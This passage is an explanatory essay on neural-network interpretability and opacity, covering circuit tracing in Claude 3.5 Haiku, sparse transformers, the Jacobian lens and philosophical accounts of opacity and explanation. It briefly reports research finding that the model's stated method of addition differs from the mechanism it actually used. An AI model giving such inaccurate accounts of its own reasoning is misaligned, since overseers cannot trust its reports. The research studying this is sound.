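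Claude's description of how it adds has the same weakness as a surrogate model, in that its steps lead to the right answer but aren't the ones Claude used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which mostly come from people who carry the 1.

### How often tracing works

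Addition is unusually easy to check because Ameisen and colleagues could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But when they labelled features only from sample texts, they made numerous mistakes, such as mistaking the feature for 6 and 9 for a general feature for sums ending in 5. For a topic such as why a model refuses a request, there is no complete set of cases to check a label against.

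Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and their own judgement of what was satisfying. They also say their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many failures come from the fixed attention patterns. In one example, the model had to pick the year World War II ended from three options, and correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because the attention layers did that and the graph doesn't explain their behaviour.

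In other cases, too much of the graph consists of error terms. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace them back to the request.

By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature can matter because it is off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, we may need to know why these features were off.

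Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect in the original model. When they made the same changes in the copy and in the original, the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

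### A plan at the end of a line

Researchers outside Anthropic can test some of these findings on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs. Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examined a well-known result about poetry.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated one for "green", the second line's last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. They concluded that the model had planned its rhyme, although they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

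Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. None of the tests found a plan at the line break. In one test, done without a transcoder, Jacopin replaced all of the model's values at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline.

Jacopin reproduced the general pattern of the original intervention result, but not the mechanism. So an intervention that works at only one token isn't enough to show that the model stores a plan there. This doesn't refute the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the small models may not plan their rhymes, and Jacopin describes the study as a stress test, not a faithful reproduction. But we can't assume that a mechanism found in one language model exists in others.

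### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers can train a network that is simple enough to trace directly, instead of tracing a copy. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

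The models were trained on Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

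The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early unit is active for any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is double or single. For this task, at least, we can follow the whole path from input to output.

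Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly outputs two closing brackets. In 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the model would wrongly output one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found that their model did make it on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method, although different methods can fail in the same way.

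Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it less capable. For the same capability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to work for the most advanced models. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

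The method may take less compute if a sparse model is trained alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between their hidden values. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. This only worked on a small four-layer model, and it doesn't show that the two models share a whole circuit, only that they share a value.

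The sparse models also help separate the two proposed sources of opacity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in a dense model. A learning algorithm set these weights too, so automatic reweighting can't be the whole reason that single weights in a dense model seem to mean nothing.

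### Many circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit that does a task on its own may not be the only one that can, as the experiment on small logical networks in the previous section showed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts 85 circuits that always give the right answer in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. Interpreting each unit as a logical operation such as AND or OR gave an average of 535.8 fitting interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

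We can see how this happens by splitting the counting unit in our first XOR network into two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight. Each has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. If we count any value above 0 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. With a single counting unit, only OR fits, because the other hidden unit already computes AND, and two AND units can't distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), which need different outputs. With two counting units, at least one must be OR, but the other can be either, so three interpretations fit equally well. Further spare units would add more.

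Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse approach. They started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. For a match, changing a step in the algorithm had to affect the output in the same way as making the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than the other.

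As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler circuits still left more than one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

These networks are tiny compared with language models, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might not have the same problem, but they argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why. The tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku were much less strict, since they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the general direction of the effects. More than one account could easily pass them. This may not matter for predicting what an intervention will do, but it matters if we want to know which algorithm the model uses.

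### Reading intermediate results

Researchers can also read some of a model's intermediate results without tracing how it produced them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. Like a saliency map, it uses slopes, but it measures how the values in a middle layer affect the output. It averages these slopes over 1,000 texts to find which words a set of values tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and token.

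In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the text the model was writing.

To test whether such values affect the model's output, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token, they replaced the representation of the model's choice with that of another item, swapping either the part of the hidden values that the lens can read or the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation. Yet swapping it brought the other item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

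The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's hidden values. A concept can also be missing from the lens even when the model is using it. The model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. According to a summary by Anthropic, when the researchers blocked the readable part, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities.

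### From single behaviours to a whole model

Present tools can trace the path from input to output for some behaviours. The circuit for closing quotation marks explains almost completely how a small model does that task. The account of how a large commercial model adds 36 and 59 is partial, but it correctly predicted the effects of several interventions. Neither account required tracing every path through the network.

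Nobody has done this for all of a language model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues say a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Their predictions are reasonably good for a few layers and much worse after that. Better tools may close this gap, but Gao and colleagues think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even a complete and accurate account of the model might be too long for anyone to understand.

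## Which properties of a model are enough to make it opaque?

If automatic reweighting and complexity are separate sources of opacity, each should make some model opaque without the other. Evidence from OpenAI's sparse models suggests that reweighting alone doesn't make a finished network unreadable.

Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes training opacity from inference opacity. A network is training-opaque when experts can't say how the data led to its parameters, and inference-opaque when they can't say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. A doctor can likewise explain a cancer diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

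Other writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to five properties. Size means having a very large number of parameters. Continuity means the values can be any number, not just yes or no. Nonlinearity means the output isn't simply a weighted sum of the inputs. Instrumentality means the parameters have no defined meaning and matter only because they help produce the right outputs. Incrementality means training changes the parameters a little at a time, using batches of data in a particular order.

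### Adding one property to a clear model

Søgaard starts with a model that people already understand, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing properties from an opaque network until it becomes clear fails as a test if more than one property causes the opacity. Søgaard compares such a network to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and would still be hard to read if the sentences were shorter.

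His starting models are small decision trees, which are sets of nested if-else questions, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which classify using counts. Suppose 100 film reviews are positive and 100 are negative. The word "good" appears in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, so it favours a positive review by three to one. "Dull" appears in 5 positive and 25 negative reviews, so it favours a negative review by five to one. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. If a new review contains both words, we therefore multiply 3 by 1/5. The odds of a positive review are 0.6 to 1, so the classifier labels it negative. This simple version ignores words that the review doesn't contain.

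We can see why the classifier gave its answer and that the 3 came from dividing 60 by 20. The order in which we counted the reviews made no difference. The model is therefore neither inference-opaque nor training-opaque.

Søgaard gets these results for the five properties:

| Property | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
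| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result for any order of the data |

Continuous values aren't enough to make a model opaque. Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities, and a decision tree can test whether a person is taller than a certain height, yet people can understand both. Engineers can build networks whose parameters have only two possible values, but on this account doing so won't make them transparent.

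Nonlinearity fails because small decision trees are nonlinear and clear. One of Søgaard's trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is XOR with the outputs reversed. He also works through two steps in a row, each with a threshold:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise

The result is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for inputs above 30. An input of 20 gives 83, and an input of 40 gives 499. A long chain of such steps would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard counts that as an effect of size.

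For instrumentality, he compares a hidden unit to a variable that combines other variables, such as momentum, which is mass times velocity, or mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that uses mass isn't opaque. But the comparison makes neural networks seem a little easier to understand than they are, because we already know what mass is, while a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that nobody has a name for. Clustering is a better example. An algorithm can sort customers into three groups by how close they are to three average customers, and we can follow the sorting even if the groups match no category we already had.

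### A million word counts

The review classifier's arithmetic stays just as simple with a vocabulary of a million words, but Søgaard does not consider this model transparent. He expects many machine learning researchers to disagree, because they can check its words one by one. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. "These eight words outweigh those four" is a crude explanation, but people can use it. In longer reviews, the number of relevant words soon exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory. Sometimes a few words are enough to settle the answer, but often no such short list exists.

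The large classifier still isn't training-opaque, because we can explain any one of its estimates by going back to the reviews and counting, no matter how many others it has.

This argument depends more on the length of the review than on the size of the model. For a ten-word review, the classifier uses the estimates for only ten of its million words, and we can explain the result as easily as before. Søgaard can still call the model opaque if most reviews are long, because the definition includes the words "in general". But then opacity depends on how many parameters affect a typical prediction rather than how many the model has. These two numbers are closer in an ordinary neural network, where a large share of the parameters can affect every prediction.

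Zerilli would call the large classifier intelligible but not fathomable, since we can inspect its parts but can't grasp it all at once. He and Søgaard agree about what people can do with such a model, but disagree about whether being able to look up each part is enough. It is enough for someone who wants to know how much the word "dull" counted against a review, but it may not be for someone who wants to know why a 5,000-word review was classified as negative.

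Size isn't strictly sufficient even for inference opacity. Suppose a model adds up a million inputs, each either 0 or 1, and gives each a weight of 1. Nobody can keep a million weights in mind, but "it counts the ones" explains every output exactly. A large model is opaque only if it has no short, accurate description. Søgaard comes close to this point when he compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. He notes that one family of methods can remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

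The number of parameters also depends on how we write the model down. Søgaard points out that we can generally translate neural networks into decision trees. He argues that if networks were always unintelligible, trees would be too, and that only size can explain why some trees are clear. But translation can change the size greatly. Take a rule that a child can understand, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1. We can extend the first XOR network to compute this with 20 hidden units and 441 parameters. A decision tree for the same rule that tests one input at a time has to test all 20, so it needs 2²⁰, or about a million, endpoints.

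### Two parameters and a shuffled data set

Søgaard's main example of training opacity is a network with only two parameters, which is far too small to be inference-opaque. He still considers it training-opaque if it learned from random batches and nobody recorded their order. Millions of examples may have changed both parameters, some of them several times. The final values may also depend on the order of the examples, as they did for the XOR network.

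Nobody could work out the order of the training examples from the final values of the model's two parameters. There are about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders for 1,000 training examples. If the computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are only 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pairs of values. On average, then, more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ orders lead to each pair.

Incremental training doesn't always have this effect. ID5R, which builds a decision tree from one example at a time, is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever order the examples come in. Two related algorithms, ID4 and ID5, don't guarantee this. Fitting a straight line by gradient descent can also reach the same best line from any starting line. When the result doesn't depend on the order of the examples or the starting line, we can explain it from the data alone.

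These cases also show that automatic reweighting is too broad a description of what makes training opaque. A computer also calculates the numbers in a Naive Bayes classifier from data, yet each number has a simple explanation. The numbers become hard to explain when an algorithm reaches them through many small steps whose effects depend on one another.

Søgaard argues that training history can't affect inference opacity. A network's random starting weights could, by chance, be the same as those another network reached after long training. The two networks would then be identical, so one couldn't be harder to follow than the other, even though only one had been trained. This shows that a network's history doesn't matter once we have its weights, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce weights that are hard to read.

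The two-parameter example is less decisive if the engineers kept their records, because they could then retrain such a small network without each example in turn. Søgaard says that the origin of a network's function is inaccessible only without the training history. If so, incrementality makes the network opaque only when the record is missing, which is a storage problem, or too long for anyone to take in. The second is again a problem of size, but of the training history rather than the model.

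Søgaard estimates the size of that history, but his figure doesn't match his description. For a network with n parameters and m batches of data, he gives at least m × n² interactions and describes this as the number of updates to n parameters. But m updates to n parameters make only m × n changes. For two updates of the XOR network's nine parameters, that is 18 changes, while his formula gives 162. His formula would be right if we wanted to count the effects of each parameter's old value on every parameter's new value, and those effects may well be part of a good explanation.

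The mistake doesn't affect his main conclusion. With ten million parameters and a million batches, the two figures are 10¹³ and 10²⁰, and nobody could read either. As a shortcut, he proposes predicting the final parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the data set. With 50 characteristics, this still involves 500 million numbers. He accepts that this shortcut may not be enough, and that predicting something simpler, such as the model's performance, would reduce the number further but could lose a lot of information.

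### Who decides what is clear?

The test depends on someone judging when a model has become opaque. Søgaard relies on common opinion when he calls small decision trees transparent, but rejects it when researchers call very large Naive Bayes models transparent. He also says that people usually consider online random forests (large collections of decision trees that learn incrementally) transparent at inference. If size is enough to make a model opaque at inference, people must be wrong about the large forests.

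Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to using simple models as the standard of transparency. They say most explainable AI researchers call a system opaque by comparing it with a linear model or a set of rules, which leaves the concept of opacity unexplained. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a neural network, because neither shows the mechanism. Researchers who study human vision may find a neural network more transparent than a set of rules, because the network can show how something built a little like a brain could do the task.

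These examples don't show that Søgaard's test gives wrong answers to his question, because he asks about the model's own workings, while the people in the examples want to understand a disease or the brain. But the examples fit Humphreys's definition, on which a model is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that people use the word for either a property of AI systems or the situation of the humans who deal with them. Søgaard's definitions mention what experts can say, but his table has no column for what the expert already knows.

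### Properties in combination

Because the test adds one property at a time, it can miss properties that cause opacity only in combination. Nonlinearity and instrumentality do little to make a small model opaque, but in a large network they can prevent us from inspecting the model part by part. We can still inspect a very large Naive Bayes model that way.

Søgaard replies that not all neural networks have all five properties, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others use only binary parameters. He also says he has found no model that is both small and inference-opaque, however it was built or trained. These replies are good evidence that size is usually involved in opacity, but they don't show that size is enough on its own. To show that, we would need to compare large models that differ in another property, such as a linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of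 parameters.

He proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, based on the lack of examples. The networks that learned modular addition look like counterexamples, because they are small by current standards and researchers still had to study them at length to find the circles inside. But he could reply that they are already large, because nobody can keep all of their weights in mind. The hypothesis needs a definition of "small" that doesn't depend on how hard a model is to understand. Otherwise, no model could count as a counterexample.

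The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched is a harder case. With a single output, such a network has only 25 parameters, and anyone can work out its output by hand. Yet tens of thousands of interpretations fitted its behaviour. If explaining an output means going through the arithmetic, this network isn't inference-opaque. If it means naming the algorithm the network uses, an expert may not be able to do that by inspection, and the hypothesis looks doubtful.

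In his abstract, Søgaard traces each kind of opacity to only one of the five properties. His test supports only his more careful later statement that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source.

### How a network learns and what it learns

In 2022, Boge divided the opacity of deep learning in another way, into how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how a network automatically changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns which features of the data the network has learned to use. He thinks how-opacity just adds to the opacity that comes from complexity, so it is continuous with the opacity of computer simulations, but he considers what-opacity distinctive of deep learning.

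Particle physics provides the clearest example. Detectors record fairly direct quantities, such as a particle's momentum. Physicists combine these into more informative ones, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. For a particle that decays into two others, the formula in suitable units is:

mass² = (sum of the two energies)² − (size of the combined momentum)²

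When the two particles each have energy 5 and momentum 3, the original particle had a mass of 10 if they fly off in opposite directions, but 8 if they fly off in the same direction. You can't tell the mass from any one of the recorded numbers alone.

Boge and Grünke describe a 2014 study by Pierre Baldi and colleagues, who trained networks to detect new particles in simulated data. Deep networks that received only the direct quantities did better than shallow networks and decision trees that also received the combined quantities, such as mass. Adding the combined quantities helped the deep networks only slightly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep networks were learning the information in those quantities by themselves.

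Researchers can find out which features a network uses without looking at its weights. In 2018, Spencer Chang and colleagues studied networks that had to pick out the decays of a hypothetical particle from ordinary collisions. They gave each collision an importance inversely proportional to how common its mass was, so that mass no longer carried any information. In one version of the task, the network's performance fell to about chance. In another, the network could still tell some of the collisions apart until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles the particles flew off at. These tests identified two features the network relied on, but didn't show how it calculated its answer from them.

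What-opacity is therefore narrower than inference opacity. We may know that a network relies on mass and still be unable to follow how its units compute it.

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network contained about the input and about the right answer as training went on. The layers first gained information about the answer and then, over a much longer phase, lost information about the input. The inputs were arbitrary patterns of points on a sphere, so the study did not test what a network might learn about physics. Andrew Saxe and colleagues later reported that the result depends heavily on the activation function.

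Boge argues that how-opacity and what-opacity are independent, because researchers can study each with variables that the other doesn't involve. The two studies support this, although he accepts that much research addresses both at once. But answering one question can help answer the other. In the modular addition networks, researchers could see the mechanism forming during training only once they knew what the finished mechanism was.

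Søgaard replies that this opacity isn't unique to neural networks. Other learning algorithms also produce large models, train incrementally and use parameters without a defined meaning. A large random forest, for example, may rely on combinations of inputs that nobody has identified. This is a good objection if Boge means that only neural networks can be what-opaque, but it doesn't affect the contrast with simulations, which aren't learning algorithms.

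### Simulations that people wrote

The simulations at ATLAS show this contrast most clearly. Boge and Grünke report that the simulation framework has about 250,000 lines of code specific to the experiment, with about 70,000 lines of comments. Automatic tests check the individual parts and how they work together. Because physicists wrote each part to represent something, a test can show whether it does what they intended. Testing a neural network can show that it is accurate, but nobody intended its hidden units to do anything in particular. Boge and Grünke therefore distinguish opacity induced by the method from opacity induced by complexity.

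Boge and Grünke also conclude that neither kind is unique to computers. Scientists have always used instruments they didn't fully understand, and learned about them by testing them. After ATLAS installed a new innermost layer in its detector in 2014, physicists used collision data to locate the material, down to individual capacitors. Boge and Grünke see research on trained networks as similar work on a different instrument.

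They also describe model-opacity, in which physicists know which features a network uses but may have no theory of what produces them. Scientists faced this problem long before machine learning. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for a pattern in the light from hydrogen, and nobody could explain it until the early quantum theory. Balmer's formula did not have Boge's what-opacity, because he wrote it himself and knew exactly which quantities were in it. So Boge could consistently agree in 2020 that model-opacity is not new and claim in 2022 that what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations.

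His reason is that the algorithm contains whatever makes a simulation's starting values lead to its results. That alone doesn't separate simulations from trained networks, because a finished network's weights contain everything it does. In a simulation, though, programmers have usually put in the important quantities on purpose and named them.

Even programs that people wrote can lose this advantage. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program follows (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened when it ran on particular hardware and data (run transparency). Climate models often lack functional transparency, because programmers add patches that keep the model working but have no basis in theory. Søgaard places both of his kinds of opacity at the functional level. Creel also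 places both the learning algorithm and the learned model at that level, but encourages others to divide it further.

Facchini and Termine distinguish three kinds of opacity by what people are unable to do. Access opacity means people can't access or understand the training data, the learning procedure or the finished model. Semantic opacity means they can't give a meaning to what the model has stored or to the steps it takes. Link opacity means they can't learn enough from the model about the thing it models. Both of Søgaard's kinds of opacity are forms of access opacity. This makes his result for instrumentality less surprising, since parameters without a defined meaning could be enough for semantic opacity even if anyone can follow the arithmetic.

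Reweighting and complexity are therefore separate sources of opacity for some questions but not for others. Either can occur without much of the other. The trained XOR network is small, but there is no individual reason for each of its weights. A simulation with a million lines is complex, although its important quantities have names. But if we want to know what a large network has learned, we usually face both problems, because its features developed during training without anyone naming them, and it has too many units and connections for us to find those features just by looking.

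## What would count as an explanation, and does a neural network lack one?

Srećković, Berber and Filipović claim that the machine learning process is an explanandum (something to be explained) that lacks an explanans (something that explains it). They say they mean the whole process, and note that writers on explainable AI often leave it unclear whether they want to explain the process or only its outcome. Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as an explanans. Philosophers of science have disagreed about this since 1948, and a model can have an explanans on one account of explanation but not on another.

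We can compare the main accounts of explanation by asking what would count, under each, as an explanation of one output. The first XOR network, which counts the ones and cancels a count of two, outputs 0 for the input (1, 1).

### Deducing the output from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim proposed the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means "relating to laws"). On this account, we explain something by deducing it from true premises, and the deduction must need at least one law of nature. For example, we can explain why a steel ball bearing rolls across a table by the law that magnets attract iron and steel and the fact that somebody has put a magnet nearby.

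Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that we can explain a neural network's output in the same way. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. The premises list every weight and connection, the image's pixel values, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. Together they entail the network's answer. For the XOR network, the formula and the two inputs entail the output 0.

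Páez objects that a list of weights isn't a law. Hempel insisted that laws are general, and that a summary of particular facts doesn't become a law by being brief. Páez considers a trained model to be a collection of such facts, made for a single purpose.

Erasmus and colleagues could answer this by dividing up the premises differently. Every ReLU unit in every network outputs its weighted sum plus its bias if that total is positive, and 0 otherwise. This rule is general, so the nine numbers can count as particular facts, like the masses of the planets in an explanation that uses Newton's laws. But the rule is true because engineers define ReLU units that way, not because it was discovered in nature. The deduction fits Hempel and Oppenheim's account only if we accept a mathematical rule in place of a law.

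Páez also argues that nobody can check which weights a network is using, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. If so, nobody can know that the premises are true. We couldn't tell from four correct outputs which of the two XOR networks produced them, but anyone who has the network's file can read the nine numbers in it. The argument therefore applies to people who can only send inputs to a company's model, but not to the company's engineers.

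The best-known objection to the account itself is that deductions can run in the wrong direction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same thing happens with the XOR network. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, we can deduce that the first input is 1 from the formula, the output 0 and the second input 1, but the output doesn't explain why the first switch on the staircase is up.

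Irrelevant premises are also a problem. All salt dissolves in water, including salt that a magician has put a spell on, so a deduction that some salt will dissolve stays valid if we add the spell as a premise. Erasmus and colleagues accept that adding the spell makes the explanation much worse, but they still count it as an explanation.

### Making the output probable

Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for events that involve chance. On this account, a statistical law and some particular facts explain an event if they make it probable, even if not certain. A patient's BRCA1 mutation, for instance, may explain why she has breast cancer. The usual objection is that we can also explain improbable events. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet smoking often explains why those who do get it became ill.

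The XOR network's calculation involves no chance, so a statistical law adds nothing to an explanation of its output. If nearly all networks with a good record on XOR output 0 for (1, 1), then this network's good record gives us a reason to expect 0. But that reason doesn't refer to any of the network's weights, and it would apply equally to any other network with a good record.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the more suitable question of why the mammogram network is accurate. Researchers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms. In a clinic, its ratings of breast density on a four-point scale matched experts' ratings 90% of the time. Erasmus and colleagues propose that the training procedure and the data make such accuracy probable. They call this explanation a sketch, and it is a thin one because it includes no statistical law from which anyone could calculate a figure near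 90%.

### Tracing the causes

Wesley Salmon thought that an explanation should show how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. On his causal-mechanical account, a causal process, such as a sound wave, carries its own structure, or a mark left on it, continuously through space and time. A causal interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other. We can explain why noise-cancelling headphones are quiet by citing two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, that cancel each other when they meet.

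Causal histories also contain a lot that doesn't matter. If you hit a billiard ball with a chalked cue, the ball carries away both momentum and a smudge of chalk. Only the momentum explains why the ball reaches the pocket, but it is hard to say why the chalk is irrelevant from a list of processes and interactions alone.

Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of each layer in the mammogram network as causal processes and the signals between units as causal interactions. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, replies that a network is a mathematical object, and mathematical objects don't have causes. The computer that runs the network does have causes, but software is a specification that many different machines can carry out.

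The XOR network illustrates this. The causal process is a pencil moving over paper when we work out the network's output by hand, and a pattern of charges moving through a chip when a computer computes it. These processes have almost nothing physical in common, but the explanation of the 0 is the same. Salmon's account suits the different question of why a particular screen displayed a 0. We would need it if a faulty memory chip made the screen display a 7.

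### Finding the parts and what they do

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described explanation in terms of mechanisms. Philosophers call this and similar views the new mechanist account. A mechanism consists of entities and activities that lead from a starting condition to a finishing condition without gaps. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist names entities such as ribosomes and messenger RNA, and activities such as binding. The mechanism starts when the RNA binds to a ribosome and finishes when the ribosome releases the protein.

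This account suits the XOR network well, because we can see what each part contributes and why the network needs it. The entities are the two hidden units and the output unit. One hidden unit counts the ones, the other measures how far the count exceeds one, and the output unit subtracts twice the excess from the count. For (1, 1), the count is 2 and the excess is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

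Critics of the account point out that some systems don't divide neatly into parts with jobs of their own. Erasmus and colleagues don't think this is a problem for neural networks, because we can always list the units, connections and signals. They add that every science treats some level as basic, so an explanation of a network doesn't need to include the electronics.

But "this unit adds up its inputs" is true of every unit in every network, and in a large network a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A wiring diagram can be complete without showing what any part does. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that current work in explainable AI divides the problem into pieces and so fails to show how trained systems work as a whole. They want researchers to use life scientists' strategies to look for a network's functional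 organisation. They think we still have to discover the mechanism of a large network, while Erasmus and colleagues think the diagram of units and connections is already enough.

### Changing one thing and watching the result

James Woodward's interventionist account will probably be the most familiar to scientists who run experiments. On this account, an explanation shows how the thing being explained would have been different if we had intervened on something that explains it. When both inputs of the XOR network are 1, the output is 0. If we change either input to 0, the output changes to 1, but if we change both, it stays at 0. So the output is 0 because the two inputs are the same, and each input makes a difference only while we hold the other fixed.

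We can also intervene inside the network. If we set the second hidden unit to 0 and leave the inputs at 1, the output becomes 2. In the second XOR network, which takes differences, that unit is already 0 for this input, so setting it to 0 doesn't change the output. Interventions on the inputs give the same explanation for both networks, so we need interventions on the hidden units to tell them apart.

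The account deals easily with magicians and chalk, because removing the spell or the smudge makes no difference to the result. The usual complaint is that it is circular, because Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, which can't teach someone what a cause is unless they already know. An intervention has to cause the change in the thing we are testing and override that thing's other causes. It must also affect the result only through that thing, and be independent of the result's other causes.

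The conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. For example, people who give up smoking may also start to exercise, which affects their health separately. The conditions are easy to meet in a network because we can set one input to 0, leave the other alone, and know that the change can reach the output only through the hidden units. Even so, this account is not among the four that Erasmus and colleagues apply. They think it includes a demand for explanations that people find deeper or more satisfying, and that this shouldn't decide whether something is explainable. But the results of these interventions don't depend on whether anyone finds them satisfying.

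### Explaining without causes

Buijsman keeps Woodward's idea but doesn't require the dependence to be causal. A network's output depends on its input because it is a function of that input, and an explanation shows this dependence. To answer most questions about networks, we only have to work out the same function for another input. We don't have to ask what would have happened if mathematics had been different, which can sound odd because 2 + 2 couldn't have been 5.

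Direction is the harder problem, because an equation holds both ways and so the flagpole objection comes back. Some philosophers have replied that the dependence runs only one way, because a change in the output doesn't correspond to any single change in the input. For example, the XOR network would have given 1 for either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Buijsman follows Marc Lange in rejecting this reply. If the second input stays at 1, only one change to the first input gives an output of 1. Tools that search for the smallest change that would get a loan application accepted can also return a single answer.

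Buijsman's own solution relies on the order in which any computer must carry out the steps. The computer needs the inputs to calculate the hidden values, and the hidden values to calculate the output. If we overwrite the output in the middle of a run, the inputs don't change. So the 0 depends on the ones, not the other way round.

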